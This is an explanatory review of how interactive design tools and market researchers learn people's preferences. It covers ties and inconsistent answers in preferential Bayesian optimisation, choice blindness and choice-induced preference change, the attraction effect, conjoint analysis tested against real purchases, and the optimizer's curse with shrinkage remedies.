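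The experiment also gave the optimiser little chance to benefit from the extra information. All three rankings used the same optimiser, which worked only from the order of the results and discarded ties and "I don't know" answers. It therefore didn't use the distances and ties that people reported in the recommended interface to choose what to show next. The optimiser also chose the settings in only about three of the roughly seven rounds per summary, and about five of the roughly nine per photo. An optimiser that used all the answers might make the extra time worthwhile, but this experiment didn't test one.

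Pairwise comparison looks like the better default for the tools of that time, because it was much faster and people were about as satisfied with the results.

### Loops that fail to settle

A richer interface cannot help much if people's answers change from one round to the next. Ou and the same three co-authors had encountered this problem in an earlier study, *The Human in the Infinite Loop* (2022). Their software simplified 3D models by removing as many surface polygons as possible while keeping the model's appearance. In each round, the person saw four versions and rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or gave 0 to skip a faulty one. The software converted the ratings into comparisons and used preferential Bayesian optimisation to adjust nine settings.

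Two professional 3D artists used the system in their daily work for three months. They started 549 sessions, of which 415 ended in the first round without any optimisation. Only 16 of the other 134, or 12%, ended with a satisfactory result. In a laboratory study with 20 people, most of them new to 3D modelling, 97 of 200 sessions ended with a satisfactory result. Ratings rose significantly in only four of the 79 laboratory sessions that lasted at least four rounds. Because each session had at most 11 rounds, the test could easily have missed smaller improvements.

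The artists' ratings were sometimes inconsistent even within a round. One artist gave two identical head models a 4 and a 1. He said he tended to give one model in each round a terrible rating, and that his ratings depended heavily on what he had seen before. He also sometimes changed his aim during a session, for example to keep more visual quality and remove fewer polygons. The other artist gave a wheel a 5 because it looked good from the front and he had missed the faulty geometry at the back.

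These mistakes have different remedies. Ou and colleagues suggest that a tool could let people save good versions and compare new ones against them, which would help when someone's standards shift. They also suggest highlighting what has changed, which might have drawn attention to the back of the wheel. Their third suggestion is to show earlier results again to check for consistency, although a different answer might reflect a new aim rather than a mistake. The same uncertainty arises when choosing itself changes a preference.

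They attribute the failures mainly to human error and to a model that assumes stable preferences. The evidence doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the software could not make a good enough version of some models. The artists' 134 sessions may also have been the difficult ones, since the artists had finished with the other 415 after one round. But poor software alone can't explain the two identical heads. That case also shows that people can answer inconsistently even when they see four results side by side on a labelled scale, much as in the interface that the later paper recommends.

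### Differences too small to notice

Other researchers have built ties into the model. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, start from the just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect. They add a threshold γ to Thurstone's model. If d is the utility of the new design minus that of the old one, and σ is the noise on each, the probabilities of the three possible answers are

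P(new is better) = Φ( (d − γ) / (σ√2) )

P(old is better) = Φ( (−d − γ) / (σ√2) )

P(no difference) = 1 − P(new is better) − P(old is better)

Suppose γ equals σ. If the two designs have equal utility, the person answers "no difference" 52% of the time and picks each design 24% of the time. If the new design is better by 2σ, they pick it 76% of the time, answer "no difference" 22% of the time and pick the old one 2% of the time. If γ = 0, they never answer "no difference", and the model reduces to Thurstone's original formula.

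A "no difference" answer now counts as evidence that two utilities are close. The software estimates γ from the answers along with the utilities. It also uses γ to choose its next question, avoiding comparisons that are likely to end in a tie and those with an obvious answer.

The method is for products that are costly to make and don't keep, so users compare each new one only with the one before it. Erarslan and colleagues tested it on seven mathematical functions, with simulated users who could not tell the two options apart in 10% to 34% of random pairs. On all seven functions, the method's predicted favourite after 30 rounds was closer in utility to the real one, on average, than the other methods' predictions were. On one function with two variables, the average gap was 0.020, compared with 0.031 when they fixed γ at zero and 0.034 for a version of EUBO adapted to the same kind of comparison.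 The differences were significant on six of the seven functions.

The simulated users followed the same formula as the model, which favours the method. EUBO did better when they never reported a tie, but the new method did better once about 10% of random pairs were ties. By that rough standard, the new method might have helped with the summaries in the six-interface experiment, where about a quarter of the pairwise answers were ties, but not with the photos, where about 6% were.

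Three operators also tried the method on a machine that makes plant-based meat substitutes. They judged each product while it was still warm, since reheating old samples would have taken too long. Over 30 rounds, each operator answered "no difference" two to four times. All three were satisfied with the final recommendation. Each then made one to four alternatives, and none preferred any of them to the recommendation. Having operators try to beat the recommendation is a better test than asking only whether they were satisfied, but a few attempts after a long session are still a weak test, and no operator used a competing method.

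The threshold works better for operators who like two products about equally than for those who can't decide between them. Erarslan and colleagues note that an operator may be unable to choose between two products that are poor in different ways, such as one that is too gummy and one that isn't fibrous enough. The model treats a "no difference" answer as a sign that the products' utilities are close, so it predicts that a clear enough improvement to either one will settle the choice. But an operator who can't weigh gumminess against fibrousness may still be unable to choose.

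## Swapped photographs and preferences that change with choosing

Someone who can't decide between two designs may pick one anyway and then come to like it because they picked it. If that happens, a tool's questions change the taste they are supposed to measure. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have studied this possibility with a card trick.

### Handing people the wrong face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a card showing the other face behind each photo. When the person pointed at a face, the experimenter laid the photos face down and slid the card from behind the chosen photo across the table. The person picked up a photo of the face they had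 just rejected, and the experimenter asked why they had chosen it.

The researchers left out two people who had seen how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. People noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Adding the swaps they identified in interviews afterwards brings the total to at most 26%. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but still no more than 27% at the time, even when the two faces were quite dissimilar. Overall, people were no better at noticing swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones.

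Most people then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Some people mentioned a feature that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the person in the new photo looked solemn.

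Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. They had already found it in a test with abstract patterns from computer wallpaper, which are closer to graphic design than faces are. Twenty people had 1.5 seconds to choose between two patterns on a screen, and they detected 19% of the swaps. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall and several co-authors tried the trick on supermarket shoppers who were tasting jam and smelling tea. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

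A person can fail to notice a swap and still have had a preference. The participants had seen each face only briefly and had no reason to suspect a trick. The researchers say most people would have spotted the swaps if asked to look for them. The participants' explanations are a bigger concern for design tools. A tool could ask users why they picked a design and treat a fluent answer as confirmation, but these participants gave equally fluent answers about faces they had rejected.

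### Choosing again after the swap

A follow-up, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), tested whether people came to prefer the face they had been led to believe they chose. Forty people each chose a face from each of 15 pairs, three of them with a swap. After explaining a choice, they rated both faces for attractiveness. They then chose from all 15 pairs again, without swaps, and finally rated every face on its own.

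People chose the same face again 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 57% of the time after a swap. When they didn't detect the swap, they chose the same face only 44% of the time, so they more often chose the face they had originally rejected. The 44% needs some caution, because people may be more likely to miss a swap when they had little preference to begin with. The 57% includes detected swaps as well, so it avoids this problem.

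In the final ratings, people scored the face they had first chosen 1.2 points higher than the other on a ten-point scale if there had been no swap. After a swap, the gap was only 0.2 points, mostly because they rated the rejected face higher.

The swap also gave people a longer look at the rejected face, and people tend to like things more as they become familiar. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 40 new participants. Half did the same card trick, but without the ratings. They repeated their first choice 83% of the time when there had been no swap and about 62% of the time after a swap. The other half saw no swaps. For six of the 15 pairs, they looked at one of the two faces for ten seconds, knowing whether it was the one they had chosen. Three of these were chosen faces and three were rejected ones. They repeated their choice 88% of the time after looking at the chosen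 face and 78% after looking at the rejected one.

The 62% was significantly lower than the 78%, so familiarity does not seem to explain the whole effect, though it may explain part of it. The fall from 88% to 78% was not significant, but with only 60 choices on each side the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The tests also treated every choice as independent although each person made several, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

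Johansson and colleagues argue that people infer what they like from what they believe they chose, much as they would infer a stranger's tastes from the stranger's choices. However, the participants had also explained their supposed choice aloud, which most people who click on a photo in a gallery never do. The experiment can't separate the effect of explaining the choice from the effect of believing they had made it.

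### Apparent changes that reveal old preferences

In 1956, long before the card trick, Jack Brehm introduced a simpler way to study the effect, called the free-choice design. People rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that came out close together, and then rate or rank the set again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. For half a century, most psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

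Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), objected that the same pattern can appear when preferences never change. Suppose someone ranks 15 posters and then chooses the one they ranked ninth over the one they ranked seventh. They may have liked the ninth poster more all along, with the first ranking slightly off. If they rank the posters again, the ninth will tend to rise and the seventh to fall, because the first ranking's errors are unlikely to repeat.

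Their clearest example comes from an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom with four-year-olds. Each child chose between two items they had seemed to like equally, A and B. A child who chose A then had to choose between B and a third item, C, which they had also seemed to like equally. The children picked B only 37% of the time, and the experimenters concluded that rejecting B had made them like it less. But three items can be in six possible orders of preference. A child who picks A over B probably has one of the three orders that put A above B:

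- A, B, C
- A, C, B
- C, A, B

B beats C in only one of these, so B should win about a third of the time even if the children's preferences are stable. A preference model makes the same inference. In the earlier photo-editing example, the person picked A, which lowered the estimated utility of B, so the model would have predicted that B would lose to a photo that nobody had compared it with.

To measure the problem directly, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose between the two rankings, and half chose after the second. In the first group, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. In the second group, the prints that students would later choose and reject moved apart by an average of 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not significant.

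In that experiment, students made twelve choices and knew they would receive only one of the posters they picked, so each choice may have mattered little to them. Chen and Risen repeated it with 100 students who expected to receive whichever print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places when students chose between the two rankings and by 0.94 when they chose after both (p = 0.06). About half of the apparent change therefore occurred without a prior choice, and the rest may have been a real effect of choosing.

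Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the proof behind the objection was incorrect as stated, though they recovered part of it. The objection does not depend only on that proof, because the experiments had already shown the pattern in people who had not yet chosen. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, also reproduced it in simulated participants with fixed preferences.

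### Experiments that answer the objection

One solution is to make sure the choice reveals nothing about the person. Sharot and two co-authors (2010) asked people to rate holiday destinations and then to choose between two that they were told had flashed up too briefly to see. The screen had actually shown nonsense. After learning which destination they had "chosen", people rated it higher than before. Their ratings did not change when a computer made the choice for them, which suggests that believing they had chosen caused the change.

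The card trick also answers the objection, because the experimenter decides which face the person is given. If preferences were stable, people would have returned to their first choice about as often after a swap as without one.

Izuma and Murayama combined four experiments that dealt with the objection and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the traditional experiments. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) later reviewed 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. It estimated the effect at 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and found no sign that journals had published only the successes. This estimate still depends on whether the corrections worked, and Izuma and Murayama had found weaknesses in several earlier corrections.

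Some experiments have found no effect. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports one in which people first compared the items directly, instead of only rating them. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports the most thorough test, which used lotteries that paid real money. Participants first chose between a target lottery and another that the researchers had randomly selected to be plainly better or plainly worse. This let the researchers control, without deception, whether people chose or rejected the target. Participants then chose between the target and a third lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

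In this large, preregistered experiment, people chose the target about equally often whether they had previously chosen it or rejected it. This is strong evidence against the idea that choosing something always makes it more appealing. But people who pick a lottery because it pays more have no reason to think they have a taste for it. Lotteries also have exact odds and prizes, whereas someone judging a poster has to decide both what matters and how well the poster does it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people's taste in posters changes as they choose.

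### Does the preference exist before the question?

These experiments bear on an older argument by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question and the options bring to mind. Their best-known evidence, from 1971, concerns pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If these reversals were only random mistakes, the opposite pattern would have been about as common, but it was much rarer. Whether people were asked to choose a bet or to price it seems to have affected which one they favoured.

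A more recent study followed preferences through a long series of choices, as a design tool does. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from 30 people who had priced 60 snacks and then made 210 choices between pairs of them. People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. For 26 of the 30, their other choices predicted a given choice better than their prices did.

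The researchers could explain the choices better by assuming that each one raised the value of the chosen snack, and lowered that of the rejected one, by an average of 18 cents. This doesn't prove that preferences changed, since choices can also correct prices that were wrong from the start. The sixty pairs that came up twice are stronger evidence. People were more likely to give the same answer when the two occasions were close together, but the gap should not have mattered if preferences were fixed and the noise was independent each time. Even so, this pattern doesn't show that choosing caused the change, because people may have remembered their recent answers or become hungrier for something salty.

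The opposing view is that people have stable preferences and their answers are noisy measurements of them. The random-utility models in the first section are based on this view. Its supporters can explain the reversals between choices and prices by saying that each form of question adds its own bias to the same preference. As evidence, they can cite the lottery experiment and how consistent people are when nobody interferes. In Chen and Risen's first experiment, one group ranked the prints twice before making the critical choice, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.86. The people who chose the same face 93% of the time also seem to have had some preference before the second question.

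The two views can both be right about different preferences. In *Preference Change through Choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2012) accept that some preferences, such as not wanting a death sentence, are too strong for any psychological trick to shift. A person may firmly dislike a lurid green photo but have only a weak preference between two warm tints. Many of the comparisons in the interactive tools involve small differences like the one between the tints, especially towards the end of a session.

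### The effect of the other options

A preference can also depend on the other options on the screen. Suppose laptop A weighs 1.0 kg and runs for 8 hours, laptop B weighs 1.6 kg and runs for 14 hours, and buyers split evenly between them. A shop then adds laptop C, which weighs 1.2 kg and runs for 8 hours. C is heavier than A and runs no longer, so hardly anyone should buy it, but adding it can make A more popular because A is clearly better than C.

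Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described this pattern, now known as the attraction effect, in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). The effect contradicts the formula that Sequential Gallery uses for a pick from several designs. If 4% of buyers choose C, the formula predicts that A and B will each fall from 50% to 48%. It can never predict that adding one option will raise another's share. A model fitted to choices that included C would therefore overestimate A's utility.

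The effect depends on how the options are presented. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it typically disappeared when people experienced a product, such as by tasting a drink, or when a picture replaced even one of the numbers, such as a photo showing the quality of a hotel room. They suggest that pictures don't allow the exact comparisons that make one option look like an inferior copy of another.

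The attraction effect is therefore a bigger concern for a tool that describes laptops by their weight and battery life than for a gallery of photos. A question that shows only two designs avoids the effect within that question, because there is no third option. Pictures can still influence how people judge other pictures, as one of the 3D artists in the previous section reported.

### When the tool's proposals shape the taste it learns

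None of these experiments used a design tool that learns from its user, so we can only infer what they imply for such tools. Unlike the card trick, a tool usually gives people the design they picked. If they really prefer that design, liking it a little more afterwards does no harm. But Johansson and colleagues point out that someone who prefers A may pick B through random variation, and their preference may then shift towards B. The same could happen to users who are indifferent or have only poor options.

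Suppose two people have no preference between bluish and golden photos, and each pick raises the utility of the chosen look by 0.1 and lowers that of the other by 0.1 (these numbers are invented for illustration). If one person happens to pick the bluish photo first, bluish has a 55% chance of winning the next comparison under the Bradley–Terry model. After five bluish picks in a row, the chance is 73%. The other person could reach the same point with golden photos, and each would then have a clear favourite that began with a random click.

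Asking more questions helps correct an unlucky first answer if preferences are stable, but it can make that answer matter more if picks change preferences. The tool could strengthen this effect, because after a bluish pick it shows more bluish photos, which gives the person fewer chances to choose anything else.

The model's accuracy would not reveal the problem. Its predictions improve as it learns the person's preferences, but also as those preferences shift toward the designs it proposes. The predicted favourite could match the person's own choice at the end of the session, even though a different first screen would have led to a different favourite.

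Whether this counts as a mistake depends partly on whether the new preference lasts. If the person still likes the bluish photo a year later, it is hard to say that the tool chose wrongly. The evidence on this is limited. In a 2012 study, Sharot and colleagues reported changes in preference lasting up to three years. Izuma and Murayama object that the choices used for comparison came three years after the original ones, and that the study reported no significant difference between the two conditions at that point.

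A tool could reduce the risk by showing early alternatives again at the end, without marking which design the person chose before. If people like a design more because they believe they chose it, a label such as "your favourite" could bias the final comparison. Sequential Gallery always puts the current best design at the centre of its grid, which may have a similar effect once users notice the pattern.

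Developers could also test for the effect directly. They could randomly assign half their users to start with mostly bluish photos and the other half with mostly golden ones, then ask everyone a week later to choose between the same two photos, one of each kind. Because the starting point is random, Chen and Risen's objection would not apply. Using the same final pair for everyone would also keep developers from mistaking a search that stopped too early for a change in taste. Another group could look at the same photos without choosing, to show how much of any difference came from familiarity alone.

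## Laptop bags and restaurant meals: predicted choices tested against real ones

In most of the design tools described so far, picking a design doesn't commit the person to anything. Market researchers can run a stricter test by asking people which products they would choose, predicting what each person will buy, and then offering them real products. They usually make the prediction with conjoint analysis, which describes a product as a list of features and estimates how much each feature adds to a person's utility.

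### A value for every feature

In *Note on Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser (2015) calls each feature's contribution to a product's utility its partworth. The utility is the sum of these partworths. Most studies now estimate partworths from choices, using the same formula that Sequential Gallery uses when a person picks from several photos.

Hauser gives the example of a laptop bag with two optional features, a handle and a mesh pocket. For one buyer, the handle has a partworth of 2, the pocket has a partworth of 1, and a price cut from $100 to $75 has a partworth of 5. Since the $25 saving is worth 5 units of utility, each unit is worth $5, so the handle is worth $10 and the pocket $5.

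Suppose a shop offers this buyer four bags at the invented prices below. If a bag's utility rises linearly as its price falls, each dollar below $100 adds 0.2.

| Bag | Price | Utility from features | Utility from price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $75 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Pocket | $85 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Handle | $80 | 2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Handle and pocket | $88 | 3 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

The predicted favourite is the bag with the handle, which gives the buyer $10 of extra value for $5. But the formula gives it only a 49% chance of being picked from the four. Even a model with exactly the right partworths would therefore predict this purchase correctly only about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a random guess. Limits like these are needed to interpret a success rate in a test with real products.

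Adding up partworths means asking far fewer questions. Sixteen features with two versions each make 65,536 possible products, but only sixteen partworths. However, this method treats each feature as worth the same whatever else the product has, which would be wrong for a phone holder on a bag whose side pocket already fits a phone.

Companies also tend to look at averages, because they are designing for a market. Hauser warns that some buyers might pay far more than $10 for a handle and others less than $1. If half of them value it at $20 and half at nothing, the average is $10. A handle for $5 extra then looks like a good deal for everyone, but the buyers who value it at nothing would be wasting their money.

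### Cutting down the possibilities

Each answer limits what the partworths can be. A buyer who turns down a handle for $20 extra must value it at less than $20, if they answered without error. Toubia, Simester and colleagues (2003) developed a method that uses these limits to choose the next question, described in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*. As the answers rule out values, the remaining possibilities form a polyhedron, a solid with flat sides.

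To illustrate the method with just two features, suppose a handle is worth between $0 and $40 to a buyer, and a pocket between $0 and $20. On a graph with the handle's value along the bottom and the pocket's value up the side, the possible pairs of values fill a rectangle.

1. The rectangle is longest in the direction of the handle, so the software asks about that: a plain bag, or the same bag with a handle for $20 more? The buyer takes the plain bag. This removes the right half of the rectangle and leaves a square.
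2. A square is equally wide in both directions, so the software might ask the buyer to choose between a handle and a pocket at the same price. They take the handle, which must therefore be worth more to them. This leaves a triangle.
3. The triangle is longest along the diagonal, which runs from buyers who value both features at nothing to buyers who value both at $20. The software therefore asks about the two together: a plain bag, or one with both features for $20 more? The buyer takes the plain bag, so the features must be worth less than $20 in total.

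Each answer has halved the area. At the centre of the remaining area, the handle is worth $10 and the pocket about $3.30. The buyer in Hauser's example, who values them at $10 and $5, would have given these three answers.

Ten features are too many to graph, so the software estimates the remaining region's longest direction by fitting an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, to it. It then chooses a question that cuts across the ellipsoid's longest axis. Its running estimate is a point near the centre of the region. The calculation is fast enough that people don't have to wait between questions.

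If every answer is treated as exact, the slicing has the same weakness as Ren and Scott's laptop search, because one careless answer can permanently rule out the buyer's real partworths. Toubia and colleagues therefore included ways to allow for errors.

### A hundred dollars to spend on a bag

*Application and Test of Web-based Adaptive Polyhedral Conjoint Analysis* (Dahan, Hauser and colleagues, 2002), an earlier working paper by the same four researchers, describes a test of the method with real purchases. The product was a new laptop bag that was not yet on sale, so nobody had experience with it. It had nine optional features, including a phone holder, side pockets and a logo, and cost between $70 and $100.

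The researchers randomly assigned more than 300 people to online questionnaires that used one of three methods:

- The polyhedral method chose each question from the person's earlier answers.
- Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, the industry standard at the time, first asked people how much each feature mattered to them. It then showed them pairs of bags that it estimated they would like about equally.
- The fixed method gave everyone the same questions, which the researchers had selected in advance to cover the features evenly.

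In each version, people compared 16 pairs of bags and said how strongly they preferred one to the other, which gives the software more information than a plain choice. They then made four more comparisons, which the researchers used only to test the predictions. After an unrelated task meant to clear their memory, they received $100 and chose one of five bags. Each bag was worse than every other in price or at least one feature, so none was an obvious bargain. People kept the bag they chose and whatever was left of the $100.

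The polyhedral method predicted both the four extra answers and the purchases more accurately than the other two methods. The agreement between the two tests is useful because a method could predict further questionnaire answers well and still predict purchases poorly.

Adaptive Conjoint Analysis did worse even though the product suited it, which makes the comparison especially convincing. People can judge a phone holder or a logo on its own, so their statements about how much each feature matters should be fairly accurate, and Dahan and colleagues expected this to help the older method.

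They did even better by combining parts of the three methods, but they made these combinations after collecting the data. When researchers try several combinations on the same purchases, some of the best one's lead is probably due to luck.

The polyhedral method's advantage probably depends on the questionnaire being short. In earlier simulations, it did better than the other two methods with many features and few questions, but all three did about equally well with enough questions. Online questionnaires are usually short because, in the researchers' experience, people's interest and reliability drop quickly after eight to twelve repetitive questions.

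The experiment shows which method predicted purchases best, but not how much accuracy was lost because the questions were hypothetical. Nobody answered the questionnaire with money at stake, so a wrong prediction could have come from the hypothetical questions, an error in the estimated partworths, or the ordinary variation that makes the favourite in the table above lose half the time.

The purchases may also have been easier to predict than an ordinary shopper's. Before choosing a bag, people had compared 20 pairs feature by feature. This may have taught them to choose the way the model assumes, and an unrelated task wouldn't undo that. They were also spending money the researchers had just given them, which may have made them less careful about the price.

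### Meals that people might have to eat

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose and what they actually choose. Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, tested whether people's answers predict their choices better when the answers have consequences. They ran the experiment in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime, using its specials as the products. Some diners answered hypothetical questions, while others answered the same kind of questions with a chance of receiving a meal they had chosen.

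Every answer matters to a diner if any one of them could decide the meal. Suppose a diner answers twelve questions, and the researchers then draw one at random and serve the meal the diner picked in it, at the price shown. The diner doesn't know which question will count, so it makes sense to answer each one as if it were the real order. Someone who picks the spiciest dish to seem adventurous may be served it. Drawing only one question also keeps the answers separate, because diners who were going to receive all twelve meals would start choosing for variety.

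The answers with consequences predicted choices outside the questionnaire better than the hypothetical answers did, and Ding and colleagues describe the evidence as strong. This experiment measures hypothetical bias better than the laptop bag experiment because it compares similar questions with and without consequences.

Real stakes could improve the predictions in two ways, which matter differently to a design tool. The first is that people might pay more attention. Carelessness shrinks all the estimated partworths by the same proportion, so the handle is still worth $10 and the predicted favourite stays the same, but the estimates are less certain.

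People might also care about different things when the money is real. Suppose each dollar reduces the bag buyer's utility by 0.5 in a real purchase, instead of the 0.2 estimated from hypothetical answers. The handle is then worth only $4, and the plain bag at $75 becomes the favourite. Asking more hypothetical questions would increase the software's confidence in the wrong bag without correcting the error.

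Better prediction alone doesn't show which of these happened. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the partworths changed relative to one another, for example whether price counted for more.

### Stakes without a finished product

A restaurant can cook any meal on its menu, but a company usually wants to ask about products that don't exist yet. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) describes a procedure that needs only one real version of the product. The researchers use a person's answers to estimate how much that person would pay for the real version. They then draw a random price, and the person buys the product at that price if the price is no higher than the estimate.

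Under this rule, a person who exaggerates their interest may have to pay more than the product is worth to them, and one who plays it down may miss a bargain. Honest answers are therefore the best strategy, as long as the person expects the model to interpret them correctly. In an experiment with iPod packages, the procedure predicted purchases substantially better than a standard questionnaire did.

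*A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* (2010) introduced an alternative called RankOrder, which uses a person's answers to predict how they would rank several real products and bases their reward on the predicted ranking. RankOrder also predicted substantially better than hypothetical choices did. In a second test, it was about as accurate as a procedure based on willingness to pay, but participants found it easier to understand and were willing to give up money to switch to it.

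Under both procedures, what people receive depends on the model's estimate and not directly on any single pick. Something similar could work for posters. A tool could tell people at the start that it will print its predicted favourite and send it to them. They would then have a reason to answer carefully, and to complain if the prediction was bad. Someone who doubts the model might instead exaggerate their answers to push the prediction towards their real favourite, so people would need some trust in the tool first.

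More recent work has not overturned these findings. According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), economists long saw hypothetical bias as a reason to reject hypothetical questions, except when valuing things people don't buy, such as natural resources. The paper cites newer studies in which carefully designed questions predicted real choices, and others in which they gave similar estimates to data on real choices, but it notes that concerns about systematic bias remain. This evidence makes hypothetical answers look more useful than economists once thought, but it is not a new test of whether a tool can identify one person's favourite product.

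### Satisfaction and missing features

In all these tests, a prediction counts as correct if the person chooses the predicted product. The tests don't measure whether the person was glad to have it. If a diner orders the predicted meal and leaves half of it, the prediction still counts as correct.

A buyer can be unhappy with a choice that a model predicted correctly. In a wine study that Hauser describes, American consumers liked screw caps much less than corks, while Australians and New Zealanders liked them equally. Americans associated screw caps with cheap wine, although the caps are better at preventing the contamination that makes a wine "corked". A model could correctly predict that an American buyer will pick the bottle with a cork, but the buyer could then open it and find the wine spoiled.

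Researchers could measure this gap by asking the diners later whether they would order the same meal again, or asking the bag buyers after a year whether they still use the bag. A tool that scores its designs by how many people click on them needs the same kind of follow-up.

A prediction can also fail because the model leaves out something that matters to the person. The laptop-bag study was a weak test of this because the five bags were all versions of one product and the questionnaire covered the features that differed between them. In a shop, a buyer might reject the predicted favourite because the strap digs into their shoulder. Even with a familiar product like a messenger bag, people's judgements of practical features can change a lot when they examine a real one instead of an online description.

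Data on real purchases include the effects of these missing features, but they don't show which feature had which effect. If the bags with handles also have better stitching, a model fitted to sales will attribute the effect of the stitching to the handle. Researchers can avoid this with a questionnaire, where they vary the handle separately and ask people to assume that everything else is the same. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* describes using both kinds of data together as a natural way to offset their weaknesses.

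Researchers can list most of the features that buyers might care about in a laptop bag. They also checked beforehand that the value of one feature didn't seem to depend on the others. Posters and photographs are harder to describe this way. A list of colours, fonts and objects can leave out the detail that makes a person like the picture, and a colour that works in one layout may spoil another.

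## Why the design with the highest predicted score tends to disappoint

A preference model that misses details of the designs will score some too high and others too low. Even if these errors average out to zero across all the designs, the model will still tend to overrate the top-scoring one, because an error in a design's favour helps it reach the top. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer’s Curse*. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate.

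### Sixteen posters and a thousand

Suppose the utilities of 16 posters follow a standard normal curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's score for each poster is its utility plus an error, which follows its own standard normal curve and has nothing to do with the utility:

score = u + e

The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal curve averages 1.77, so the highest score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Utility and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so a high score is on average half utility and half error. The top-scoring poster therefore has an expected utility of only 1.25.

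| Number of designs | Highest score | Utility of that design | Utility of the real favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With 1,000 posters, the disappointment (the score minus the utility) grows from 1.25 to 2.29. But the person also gets a much better poster, so the larger search was worth doing. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, similarly argues that the choice may be sensible and that the mistake is to believe the estimate.

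The optimizer's curse doesn't require normal distributions, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows. The top-scoring design has at least as high a score as the real favourite, and at most as high a utility, so its error (score minus utility) is at least as large. If the scores are unbiased, the real favourite's error averages zero, so the top-scoring design's error averages zero or more.

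The disappointment is smaller when one design is clearly the best. With three equally good designs and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 1, it averages 0.85. If the three designs instead have utilities of −1, 0 and 1, the best design gets the top predicted score 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error in the original paper, which gave 0.22 for this case.

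The disappointment also tends to be smaller when the designs have similar prediction errors. Two posters that differ only in their shade of blue probably have nearly the same error, so picking the one with the higher score adds little to the expected overestimate. The top-scoring design from a thousand small variations on one poster should disappoint less than the top-scoring design from a thousand unrelated posters, though the variations also offer less chance of finding something much better.

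### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior before choosing. In the normal case, this pulls every score towards the average utility m:

expected utility = m + (score − m) × Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(e))

In the poster example, m is 0 and the fraction is ½, so a poster with a score of 2.50 has an expected utility of 1.25. The formula needs no extra correction when that poster is picked for having the highest score, because it already gives the average utility of posters with that score.

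Shrinking the scores corrects the prediction but does not improve the choice here. Halving all 16 scores leaves them in the same order, so the person still gets the same poster, with an expected utility of 1.25, not 1.77. Even after shrinkage, each poster's utility has a standard deviation of 0.71 around its estimate, which only more information about the posters can reduce.

Shrinkage can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The highest of these nine labels is 60, so someone who trusts the labels picks that box and gets five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box holds.

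The variance of the nine labels is about 72, and the dice alone would produce about 66, which leaves very little for real differences between the boxes. If we estimate the prior from these labels, the 60 shrinks to about 49.4, almost all the way to their average, and the box labelled 50 becomes the better choice.

This is a simple version of hierarchical Bayes, one of two remedies that the statistics post recommends. The other, the parametric bootstrap, simulates new data from the fitted model, repeats the whole selection and measures how much the winner's estimate exceeds its true value in the simulation. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) develops the hierarchical approach for sets of experiments and lets the amount of shrinkage vary between them.

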